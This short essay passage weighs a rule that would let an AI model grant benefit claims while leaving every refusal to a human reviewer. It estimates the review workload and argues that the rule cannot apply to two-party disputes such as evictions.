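A narrower rule would let the model grant benefit claims but leave every refusal to a person. If the model would have refused 300 of 1,000 claims and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 150 hours. The public would still pay for wrongful grants. The rule can't work in a dispute between two people, such as a landlord seeking to evict a tenant, because either verdict refuses somebody. A person would therefore have to decide every contestable case.
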